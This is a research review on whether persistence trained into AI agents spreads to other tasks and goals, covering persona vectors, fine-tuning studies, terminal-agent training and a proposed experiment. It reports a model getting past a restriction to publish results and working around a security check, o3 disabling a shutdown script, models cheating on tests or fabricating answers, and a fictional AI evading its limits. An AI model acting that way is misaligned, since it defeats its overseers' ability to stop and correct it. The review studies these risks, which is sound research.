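A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found such directions with a method that Runjin Chen's group had applied to personality traits in 2025:

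1. Write one instruction that tells the model to show the trait and another that tells it to avoid the trait.
2. Put questions to the model under each instruction, and collect one set of answers that show the trait and one set that don't.
3. At one layer of the model, average the activations over the words of each answer, and then over all the answers in each set.
4. Subtract the average for the answers without the trait from the average for the answers with it.

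Suppose a layer had only three numbers, averaging (2, 5, 1) with the trait and (2, 1, 1) without it. The persona vector would be the difference, (0, 4, 0). Researchers strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model works, which they call steering. Adding half of the vector to activations of (3, 2, 0) gives (3, 4, 0). Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used a similar subtraction to find their signal that a task was going badly.

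Chen's group showed that persona vectors could be used to predict and control the character changes that narrow fine-tuning caused. With a reliable vector for persistence, researchers could check whether training on software repair shifted a model's activations along that vector during other tasks.

### How far a trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a rule that governs how a trained trait spreads. They fine-tuned five open models on answers that either gave unsafe advice or were sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. They taught unsafe advice with medical or extreme-sports questions, then tested for it on those subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself and social questions. They taught sycophancy with legal or medical questions, then tested for it on those subjects and on finance, security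 and sports. They varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings, and used another language model to judge whether each answer showed the trait.

For each pair of domains, the rate outside the training domain rose with the rate inside it along roughly the same line, whichever model or settings they used. To see the line, they converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Writing z for this position, the relation is:

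z(outside) = α + β × z(inside)

The slope β describes how quickly the trait appears elsewhere as it grows in the training domain, and α is the outside position when the inside rate is 50%. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, the formula predicts that a model giving unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions will also give it on 31% of do-it-yourself questions. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the predicted do-it-yourself rate rises to 54%.

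The line accounted for at least 90% of the variance in all 14 of the main domain pairs. It was less accurate when Mukherjee and colleagues used it to predict the behavior of a model they had left out of the calculation, explaining a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. Some models also departed from the shared line. When the training questions were about extreme sports and the test questions about medicine, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

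Sycophancy spread almost completely, so models flattered users about as often outside the training domain as inside it. Unsafe advice spread less, and how far it spread depended on which layers of the model the training could change. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical questions, the slope for do-it-yourself questions was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Standard methods of restraining training reduced the spread mostly by weakening what the model learned.

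The traits tested did not include persistence, and because the slopes for sycophancy and unsafe advice differed, neither can be used to estimate the slope for persistence. All the tests also consisted of answers to questions, so the domains differed in subject but hardly in form, whereas software repair and web research differ in both.

Researchers could extend the method to persistence by training many copies of a model on software repair with different settings. They would then record how often each copy kept going despite clear evidence that its task was blocked, both in software repair and in web research. If the rate in web research did not change as the rate in repair rose, persistence would not be spreading.

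### The search for a persistence trait

Few researchers have looked for persistence directly. Zeng and colleagues studied 53 traits in two open models, including conscientiousness and nine traits relevant to agents, such as being goal-oriented and resourceful, but not persistence. All nine agent traits scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering, and steering raised them by only about two to four points on average. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these traits are part of how the models normally work.

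These scores are more like answers to a grit questionnaire than observations of behavior. One question, for example, described a teammate that had stopped work shortly before a deadline and asked the model how it would proceed.

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, studied persistence along with autonomy, eagerness to use tools, attitude to risk and deference to the user. Yap defined persistence as willingness to retry, readiness to vary the strategy and reluctance to hand a problem over. Using pairs of prompts meant to bring out or suppress each trait, Yap found a direction for each trait in the activations of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. Yap then steered the model along each direction in 50 agent tasks of at most five turns.

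The results for persistence were the weakest. The direction explained 56% of the variance between the two kinds of prompt, compared with 74% to 87% for the other traits, and no strength of steering made the model do significantly more work. At one strength, steering toward persistence reduced the number of turns, which was the study's measure of persistence. Steering mainly made the model stop asking the user for help.

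Steering toward each of the other four traits also made the model less likely to ask questions. Yap concludes that all five directions mainly affect one tendency, to act independently or to defer. The evidence supports this better for autonomy than for persistence. When Yap steered toward autonomy, the model replaced questions with work, and its other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10 per task. Steering toward persistence also eliminated the questions, but without a comparable rise in work. The study's measure still counts this as greater autonomy, because a model that does no work also asks no questions.

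Five turns are too few to observe much persistence, so the experiment can't rule out a persistence trait. The link with asking for help is still worth testing, because many agents in Chen and colleagues' ImpasseBench experiment worked far longer on blocked repairs when they had no tool for requesting help. Training that made a model less inclined to ask for help could make it work longer on blocked tasks without making it more determined.

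Conscientiousness, the human trait closest to grit, has received more attention. In *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), strengthening a feature linked to conscientiousness raised a model's score for ethical competence from 0.46 to 0.62 on a test of social skills, while weakening it lowered the score slightly, to 0.44. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports that steering conscientiousness had a fairly small effect on performance, in the same direction across most models and tasks. Neither result concerns how long a model keeps trying.

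The rise in ethical competence suggests that a trait close to persistence could bring other traits with it. An agent that became more dutiful as well as more determined might work longer on a hard repair but also stop more readily when a user told it to. Persona-level generalization could therefore spread persistence to new tasks without making an agent pursue goals nobody assigned.

### Terminal agents trained on longer records

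The most direct evidence on trained persistence comes from Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate about 59,000 records of a stronger model completing jobs at a command line. They made four versions that differed only in how much of each record the model learned from, with cutoffs of roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. Each version made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs.

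The table shows the number of successes, with the average number of steps per attempt in brackets where Dang and colleagues report it.

| Task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Modernizing a Fortran build | 2 of 8 (10.5) | 3 of 8 (15.5) | 3 of 8 (11.6) | 7 of 8 (12.9) |
| Recovering an archive's password | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 (27.1) | 5 of 8 (32.6) |
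| A task in the text editor Vim | 4 of 8 (28.3) | 5 of 8 (13.0) | 1 of 8 (18.8) | 3 of 8 (23.1) |
| Writing a simple web scraper | 2 of 8 (6.9) | 8 of 8 (7.4) | 3 of 8 (7.3) | 5 of 8 (9.3) |

Longer records helped the model recover from errors. The Fortran build always fails at first, so every success requires a recovery. The 16,000-token version succeeded more than twice as often as the 8,000-token version and took fewer steps, so it seems to have learned to make better repairs as well as to keep trying for longer. On the web scraper, the 4,000-token version sometimes saw the faulty output and judged it acceptable.

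Dang and colleagues also conclude that training on the longest records made the model persist too long on tasks that a model trained on shorter ones could already solve. On the Vim task, the 16,000-token version succeeded in three of eight attempts, compared with five of eight for the 8,000-token version, and took nearly twice as many steps. In failed attempts at the web scraper task, it often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem, and then got stuck making repeated corrections or broke the script.

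The Vim result is weak evidence by itself. Dang and colleagues say that a difference of one or two successes in eight attempts could be due to chance. The version trained on the shortest records also took the most steps, which doesn't fit the idea that persistence rises steadily with the length of the training records.

The average length of successful attempts across all tasks rose from 10.8 steps in the 12,000-token version to 12.7 in the 16,000-token version. But the two versions did not solve the same tasks. The longest records helped most on tasks that need long recovery, and successes on those tasks raise the average even if the model takes no more steps on any other task.

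A comparison with equal success rates is more convincing. On a task of repairing a software package, the 16,000-token version succeeded every time and took 17.5 steps on average. Dang and colleagues also trained a version in two stages, first on short records and then on the half of the longer ones that the model found easiest to predict. It also succeeded every time but averaged 9.9 steps. The first version's extra steps were therefore unnecessary, and changing the training examples and schedule removed them.

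Even so, the experiment shows near transfer at most, because the training and tests all took place at a command line. A habit of finishing early could also explain much of the pattern. The model trained on the first 4,000 tokens learned only how short jobs end, so it may have picked up this habit, as the web-browsing agent in *Back to Basics* did.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's report of July 2026 concerns a much more capable model, designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model kept trying where earlier ones had stopped, and it also looked for ways around its restrictions. In one case, it had been told to share a result only internally, but participants in the public benchmark it was working on were instructed to publish their results. The model followed the benchmark's instruction and spent an hour getting past a restriction so that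 it could publish.

OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model further. The company had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it says that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that examines the whole run and can pause it, then restored limited access. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

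The success of the memory training suggests that forgotten instructions caused some of the unwanted persistence. If a general drive to finish had been the whole cause, reminding the model of its instructions should have done little. However, OpenAI gives no figures, and it changed the training and the monitoring together, so it's unclear from the quiet weeks afterward what the training achieved alone. Forgetting also doesn't explain every incident. In another case, the model told the user in its comments that it was working around a security check, so it clearly knew about the check.

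### Learning by imitation and by reward

Most evidence that traits spread comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce supplied answers. Those answers can come from a character very different from the model's usual one, and every word pushes the model toward that character. Dang and colleagues also used supervised training. But developers often train agents to finish tasks through reinforcement learning, which strengthens or weakens behavior the model already produces.

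Traits can still spread during reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented most of the spread. The classroom request had a similar effect in Betley's experiment. These results suggest that the spread depends on what a behavior implies about the model's character.

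If training an agent to persist also changes its general character, the change would depend on how the agent succeeded in its long runs. An agent that earns its reward by patiently testing one repair after another behaves like a diligent engineer and might become more careful on other tasks. One that earns it by altering the tests behaves like someone who will do anything to finish, and might become more willing to break rules, even if its runs were just as long.

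### Trait change against simpler explanations

An agent's runs can become longer after training without any change in its character. The table shows what each explanation predicts for tasks unlike those in training.

| Explanation | What should happen on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|
| A stronger persistence trait | Longer efforts everywhere, even with unfamiliar tools and error messages |
| Longer learned routines | Longer efforts only where the tools or messages resemble those in training |
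| Greater ability | More successes on solvable tasks, but no extra steps once a task is clearly hopeless |
| Forgotten instructions | More broken limits late in long runs, and fewer after a reminder |
| Less inclination to ask | Fewer requests for help from the start, even in short runs |

Greater ability probably accounts for many longer runs, since a model that can solve more long tasks will complete more long runs, however tenacious it is. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an open model on 15,000 command-line tasks, with some attempts running to more than 300 tool calls. The model's success rate on tasks outside the training set rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. The researchers rewarded partial progress, and they monitored the length of runs during training in case the model learned to collect these rewards without doing useful work.

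An agent can also stop early because it lacks ability rather than tenacity. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on jobs that took an average of 239 steps. When agents ended a run early, it was often because they had failed to check their work properly. Training an agent to check its work would make it continue longer for a good reason.

Liu and colleagues replaced tasks partway through, and their results support an explanation based on routines. After ordinary reinforcement learning, models repeated more actions from the old task. In all three environments, they also gave less weight to the words of the task description. Both changes would make an agent carry on with familiar steps when its instructions called for something else, and neither requires a more persistent character. The effect of Lee and colleagues' instruction to see a task through doesn't require one either,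 since it came from the prompt and not from training.

No experiment has yet separated the possible explanations for persistence. Routines, ability and forgotten instructions explain the existing results at least as well as a change of character does, and the one direct search for a persistence trait found little evidence of one. But that search covered only a single model and very short tasks, and emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change behavior far outside the subject of the training.

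A fairer test would start with a model that had not yet learned to work as an agent. Researchers would train one copy on long software repairs and another on short ones of similar difficulty. They would then give both copies blocked tasks in web research and office work, with a reminder of the limits at every step and an easy way to ask for help. If the copy trained on long repairs still worked longer after the evidence showed that a task was hopeless, forgetting the limits could not easily explain the difference. Repeating the test after both copies had learned to ask for help equally often would show whether any remaining difference came from something more like tenacity.

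## The argument from human persistence to AI agents, premise by premise

No experiment has yet shown whether tenacity that an agent learns on one kind of task spreads to others, so the case for expecting it to spread rests largely on a comparison with people. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Training rewards AI agents for persisting on many kinds of task.
2. In people, rewarded persistence becomes a general disposition.
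3. Agents learn from reward in much the same way as people do.
4. Trained tenacity will therefore spread to tasks unlike those in training.
5. It will also spread to goals nobody assigned, and agents will resist instructions to stop.

The fourth step is plausible if the first three are true. The fifth adds something new, because the earlier steps don't cover goals or instructions to stop.

### Whether training rewards persistence

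Reinforcement learning strengthens persistence only where persisting led to success. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this with small language models trained from scratch on nine million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the player must open a chest and has a key and a hammer. The key normally works four times in five, but on a few chests only the hammer works. A failed attempt with the key looks the same on both kinds of chest, so the player has to decide how many failures justify switching.

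Suppose 5% of chests are the unusual kind. After the key fails once, the chance that the chest is unusual is 21%, and after it fails twice, 57%. With one try left, switching to the hammer is the better bet once that chance passes about 44%, so the player should try the key twice and then use the hammer. Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to stick with the key after one failure and to switch after two. Before training, they chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Afterward, the figures were 10% and 77%.

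But the models had to try the hammer for training to reward it. When they made a timely switch in at most one of 232 decisions in the original games, none of 90 training runs taught them to switch, and they became even less likely to do so. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded.

The puzzles had no option to quit, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning can't strengthen honest reports that a bug is unfixable if those reports always score zero, and that it discourages them whenever another attempt at the same task succeeds.

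Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, found a related failure in a small model that used tools for map queries and calculations. When a necessary tool permanently stopped working, the model trained by reinforcement learning often recognized that the tool had failed but still made up an answer. They attribute this to rewards designed as if every problem had a solution.

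The opening claim of the argument needs narrowing. Training rewards finishing and often gives no credit for stopping when stopping is right. That can lead agents to prolong hopeless runs, but it can also lead them to make up an answer quickly, which takes no persistence.

### How general rewarded persistence is in people

In humans, rewarded persistence sometimes spreads. It probably spreads further after varied practice, and more readily to situations that share a cue with the training, but the effects in modern studies are small or mixed. This is a weaker claim than the argument needs, and it supports only the conclusion that trained tenacity may spread somewhat.

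### How agents differ from people

A difference between agents and people can affect how long an agent persists, how far its persistence spreads, or both.

| Difference from people | Persistence on a hopeless task | Spread of trained persistence |
|---|---|---|
| No fatigue or hunger | Longer | No clear effect |
| No competing uses of time | Longer | Less, if a feeling of effort is what links different tasks |
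| No reputation to protect | Shorter | No clear effect |
| Weights fixed during use | Does not change with experience | Stays as it was at release |
| Goals supplied by the prompt | No clear effect | Less likely to reach goals nobody assigned |
| Budgets set from outside | Shorter | No effect, but short budgets can hide it |
| Far more training attempts | Longer or shorter, depending on what succeeded | Further, if the tasks vary |
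| Developers can train stopping directly | Shorter | Less, if the habit of stopping spreads too |

Psychologists disagree about why people stop working on demanding tasks. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* lists four proposed causes: the energy the work uses, the appeal of other activities, limits on how much the brain can process at once, and a gradual weakening of the systems that control effort. An agent does not tire, but it may forget its instructions during a long run.

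Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, trace the feeling of effort to the appeal of other activities. In their theory, some mental systems can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using them for one task has an opportunity cost, the loss of their next-best use. People feel the comparison between the costs and benefits of continuing as effort. According to *Feeling the force*, the alternative can be as simple as daydreaming, which is always available and immediately pleasant. A hard task feels more effortful because it leaves less room for daydreaming.

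Suppose finishing an essay is worth 60 points to a student, and daydreaming is worth 2 points a minute. If she expects to finish in 20 minutes, writing is worth 3 points a minute and she continues. If she then realizes she needs 40 more minutes, writing is worth only 1.5 points a minute. The work starts to feel like a strain, and her mind wanders. If she had a phone in reach that was worth 4 points a minute, writing would have felt hard even when she expected to finish in 20 minutes. The theory is disputed, and *When do we experience effort?* rejects it along with other explanations that treat effort as a signal of costs.

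An agent in the middle of a run has no better activity to switch to. The company pays for the computing time and could use it for something else, but that cost affects the agent only if developers include it in the reward. The agent will therefore tend to persist longer than a person would. The same difference weakens the argument that trained persistence spreads to other tasks. In Eisenberger's theory, a feeling of effort links different tasks, so without that feeling some other mechanism has to connect software repair to web research.

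An agent has no reputation to protect either, so this cause of human over-persistence should matter less for agents, although a model may imitate people who persist for that reason.

An agent's weights are fixed during use, so a week of pointless runs can't teach it to give up sooner, and successes can't make it more persistent. Developers can also correct every copy at once by releasing a new version.

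Each prompt supplies a new goal, so an agent needn't carry one from job to job. Behavior can still carry over, however. In the task-replacement experiment by Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning made models more likely to repeat an action that suited the old task.

A short run limit stops tenacious and indifferent agents alike, so the two may look the same. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), researchers trained agents with a limit of 16 turns and tested them with 64. Their best model got stuck repeating the same commands on 39% of the tasks it never solved and ran out of turns on 26%, with some overlap. On the other 49%, it ended early with a wrong answer.

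Developers can also have separate software decide when to stop an agent. *AgentStop* (2026) describes a program that ends unpromising runs to save energy. When trained on one set of factual questions and tested on another, it scored 0.64 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program trained on one model's runs worked less well on another's, so developers would probably need to retrain it for each new model.

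The amount of training matters because a rare behavior may need many successes before it takes hold. A standard run in the puzzle experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues had 102,400 attempts, divided into groups of attempts at the same puzzle. They could predict whether a run would teach switching from the number of groups likely to contain at least one win by switching. About 35 such groups gave even odds, 10 gave roughly one chance in ten, and 80 gave nine in ten. The threshold is specific to their puzzles, but if commercial training works similarly, a behavior that never appears in a small experiment could emerge in a much larger one.

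When the model did learn to switch, the habit also spread widely. Of 210 runs, 138 taught it to switch on none of the nine kinds of obstacle tested, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, yet its chance of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It seemed to have learned a general rule of trying the other tool after a failure. This is good evidence that a response to failure can spread, but only between similar obstacles, since all nine had the same form.

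Finally, developers can train an agent to stop. Lv and colleagues trained their model to imitate successful records, and it admitted defeat on only 0.2% of tasks in which a necessary tool had failed for good. They trained another version with 30% of the examples altered, some to end in a fatal error and a refusal, and it admitted defeat on 99.6% of such tasks. This version also did much better than the first on solvable tasks with changed tools, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

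Other training has had mixed effects. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) measured how often agents asked another question when a task was unfinished and how often they stopped when it was finished. Each trained version improved on one measure and got worse on the other. Developers can therefore influence when agents stop, but the agents may lose some useful persistence.

### What agents and people have in common

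Agents also resemble people in ways that support the argument. They learn from human writing, so training on long tasks could strengthen a general trait of persistence that they already represent, as narrow training has strengthened other traits. But the one direct search for such a trait found little evidence of it.

Agents and animals can also learn from success after failure. Irregular rewards made rats more persistent, and an agent may likewise become more persistent if its successful training runs contained many failures.

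But some apparent persistence in agents has no clear human equivalent. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models often repeat a tool call that has just failed, because the failed call is still in the text and makes the same wording more likely. An agent that repeats itself 30 times may therefore look tenacious when it is only copying. An instruction not to repeat calls changed the repetition rate by −17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −44 to +12, so it may have had no effect.

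The comparison with people is therefore strongest for learned responses to failure, which can spread between tasks of similar form. It gives much less reason to expect tenacity to spread to very different work.

### Whether tenacity is part of ability

The comparison with people would matter less if tenacity were part of ability, because ability does spread across tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how software would respond to an agent's actions. In one experiment, the reinforcement learning stage used only command-line data. Within 100 training steps, the model's score rose by 14.2 points on command-line work, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on other tool calls. The model was predicting responses rather than doing the jobs, but what it learned clearly applied beyond the command line.

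The LessWrong essay *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”* argues that tenacity and ability converge at very high levels. It suggests that people who worry about superintelligent AI taking over should use "intelligence" to mean the capacity to keep trying after failure, find unusual resources and see a problem in an entirely new way. A system without this capacity would eventually get stuck and give up, and someone would then build one that didn't. The essay concedes that current language models can do difficult work without much of this capacity, by knowing a lot and matching patterns. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) argues more modestly that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects.

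The opposing view appeared in a LessWrong discussion of o1, an OpenAI model that had got past a broken service to win a seemingly unwinnable hacking challenge. One participant replied that giving up is one of the actions an agent can choose, and that an agent that pursues its goal no matter what is just strongly biased against it. Developers could train the agent to give up when people would want it to, the participant argued, without making it much worse at anything else. It would then be nearly as effective as an agent that never gave up, and easier to sell.

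The participant pointed to game-playing programs that don't maximize everything they could. A program that plays the board game Hex often takes a slow route to a win that is already certain, because its training rewarded only winning. However, an agent facing an obstacle has not yet won, so the example is little help in predicting when the agent would give up. The program's developers also tried penalizing long routes to victory, but this either had no effect or made the program play worse, so unnecessary persistence is not always easy to remove.

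How much tenacity adds depends on how hard the task is. Suppose one agent quits after 20 failures and another after 200, and each attempt has an independent chance of success. If that chance is 10%, the first agent solves 88% of tasks and the second nearly all of them. If it is 1%, the first solves 18% and the second 87%. The two sides can therefore both be right about different tasks, because extra persistence adds little on moderately hard work but much more on problems at the edge of what the agent can do.

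The calculation assumes that each new attempt is as good as the last, which is often false. Commenters on the essay pointed out that software can easily make a model continue, but that models lack the discernment to tell which attempts deserve more work. The repeated commands in *Endless Terminals* fit this view.

Dang and colleagues trained a model on records of different lengths. The version trained on records of up to 16,000 tokens solved 26 different tasks at least once, while the version trained on up to 12,000 solved 29. They recovered from errors in about the same number of successful attempts, 83 and 82, but those attempts took an average of 15.1 steps for the 16,000-token version and 12.6 for the 12,000-token version. Beyond a certain point, longer examples taught the model to take more steps without solving more tasks. However, this was one small model, and the essay's claim is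 about systems far more capable than any that exist.

### An experiment on whether tenacity spreads

To test whether trained tenacity spreads, researchers would have to train persistence in one domain, hold ability fixed and measure when agents stop in others. Existing studies have done parts of this. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning in one domain and tested them in others, but it measured success rather than stopping. Dang and colleagues varied the length of the training records and little else, but they tested the model only on command-line tasks.

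A combined experiment could start with copies of one model and train them all on software repair, with the same number of attempts. The copies would differ in the kind of success they had:

- **Slow-success copies** get repairs that usually work only after many failed tests.
- **Quick-success copies** get repairs that usually work after one or two.
- **Stop-trained copies** get the slow repairs mixed with impossible ones, on which a correct report of the obstacle earns full reward.

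The researchers would then give each copy solvable tasks in web research, spreadsheet work and an unfamiliar puzzle game. To hold ability fixed, they would compare only copies that solved about the same share of tasks in a domain. This selection could introduce its own bias, so they should also report results for every copy.

In those domains, the main test would use tasks that the agent cannot complete alone. As in the ImpasseBench study, the researchers would decide in advance what evidence is enough to show that the agent needs help. They would then count each copy's attempts after it had that evidence, excluding repeated commands, and record whether the run ended in a report, a shortcut or an exhausted budget. Every copy would have the same instructions, the same generous budget and an easy way to ask for help.

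Suppose the slow-success copies make 12 further attempts on blocked repairs and the quick-success copies make 4, a difference of 8. If the difference in web research is 0.5 attempts, only about 6% of the trained persistence has spread, and local habits are the better explanation. If it is 6 attempts, 75% has spread, which would be strong evidence of a general disposition, especially if the figure for the puzzle game were similar.

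The researchers would need many training runs of each kind, because identical training succeeded in some runs of the puzzle experiment and failed in others. If each run has an even chance of teaching the behavior, three runs will all turn out the same way 25% of the time, and luck could be mistaken for a reliable result. With ten runs, the chance is only 0.2%.

### Why new tasks do not imply new goals

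Even if the experiment showed that tenacity spreads to every kind of task, it would not show that agents would adopt goals nobody assigned or resist being stopped. An agent could work relentlessly on whatever a user assigned and treat the user's "stop" as the end of the assignment. To resist, according to Chin, the agent would have to see a person's intervention as one more obstacle to overcome. The argument therefore needs another premise, that agents don't distinguish an instruction to stop from a failed test or a missing file.

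Training might produce that confusion if it contains many obstacles and no interruptions. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of math problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a script to shut them down. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. Palisade suggested that training on math and programming might reward models for getting around obstacles.

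One instruction prevented most of o3's interference, so the model could usually distinguish a legitimate stop from an obstacle once the prompt made the difference clear. But Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time after Palisade strengthened its instructions. Tenacity alone can't easily explain these differences between models, though nobody measured how tenacious each model was. Chin stresses that the researchers designed such tests to provoke rare behavior, and that the results don't show a drive to survive.

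Tenacity also does not create goals by itself. Some safety researchers expect current training, which uses tasks that last a week at most, to teach models to pursue immediate reward rather than long-term ambitions of their own. An agent might still have an unwanted aim for other reasons, such as a misread instruction, and tenacity would then make it more dangerous. If each step of a run had a 0.1% chance of revealing a way around a restriction, an agent that stopped after 50 steps would find one about 5% of the time, and an agent that worked for 1,000 steps would find one about 63% of the time. OpenAI also warns that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

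The LessWrong essay gives a reason to think that the two kinds of spread are linked. It discusses Sable, a fictional AI from a book about AI takeover. Sable's developers trained it both to keep looking for new approaches and to stay within its restrictions. The essay argues that training to keep trying applies to every problem, while training to respect restrictions covers fewer situations. As Sable looks for new ways to solve math problems, it drifts into a way of thinking that its safety training doesn't cover, and so gets past its restrictions without intending to.

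This argument depends on tenacity spreading further than restraint, which nobody has established. Lv and colleagues showed that a model can learn to admit defeat, but they tested it in the same simple environment they used for training. The proposed experiment would be a better test because researchers could compare how far the stop-trained copies' restraint and the slow-success copies' persistence each carried over into web research and the puzzle game. In further runs, the user would tell the agent to stop halfway through a solvable task, when it has the most reason to continue, and researchers would count the commands each copy issued afterward.
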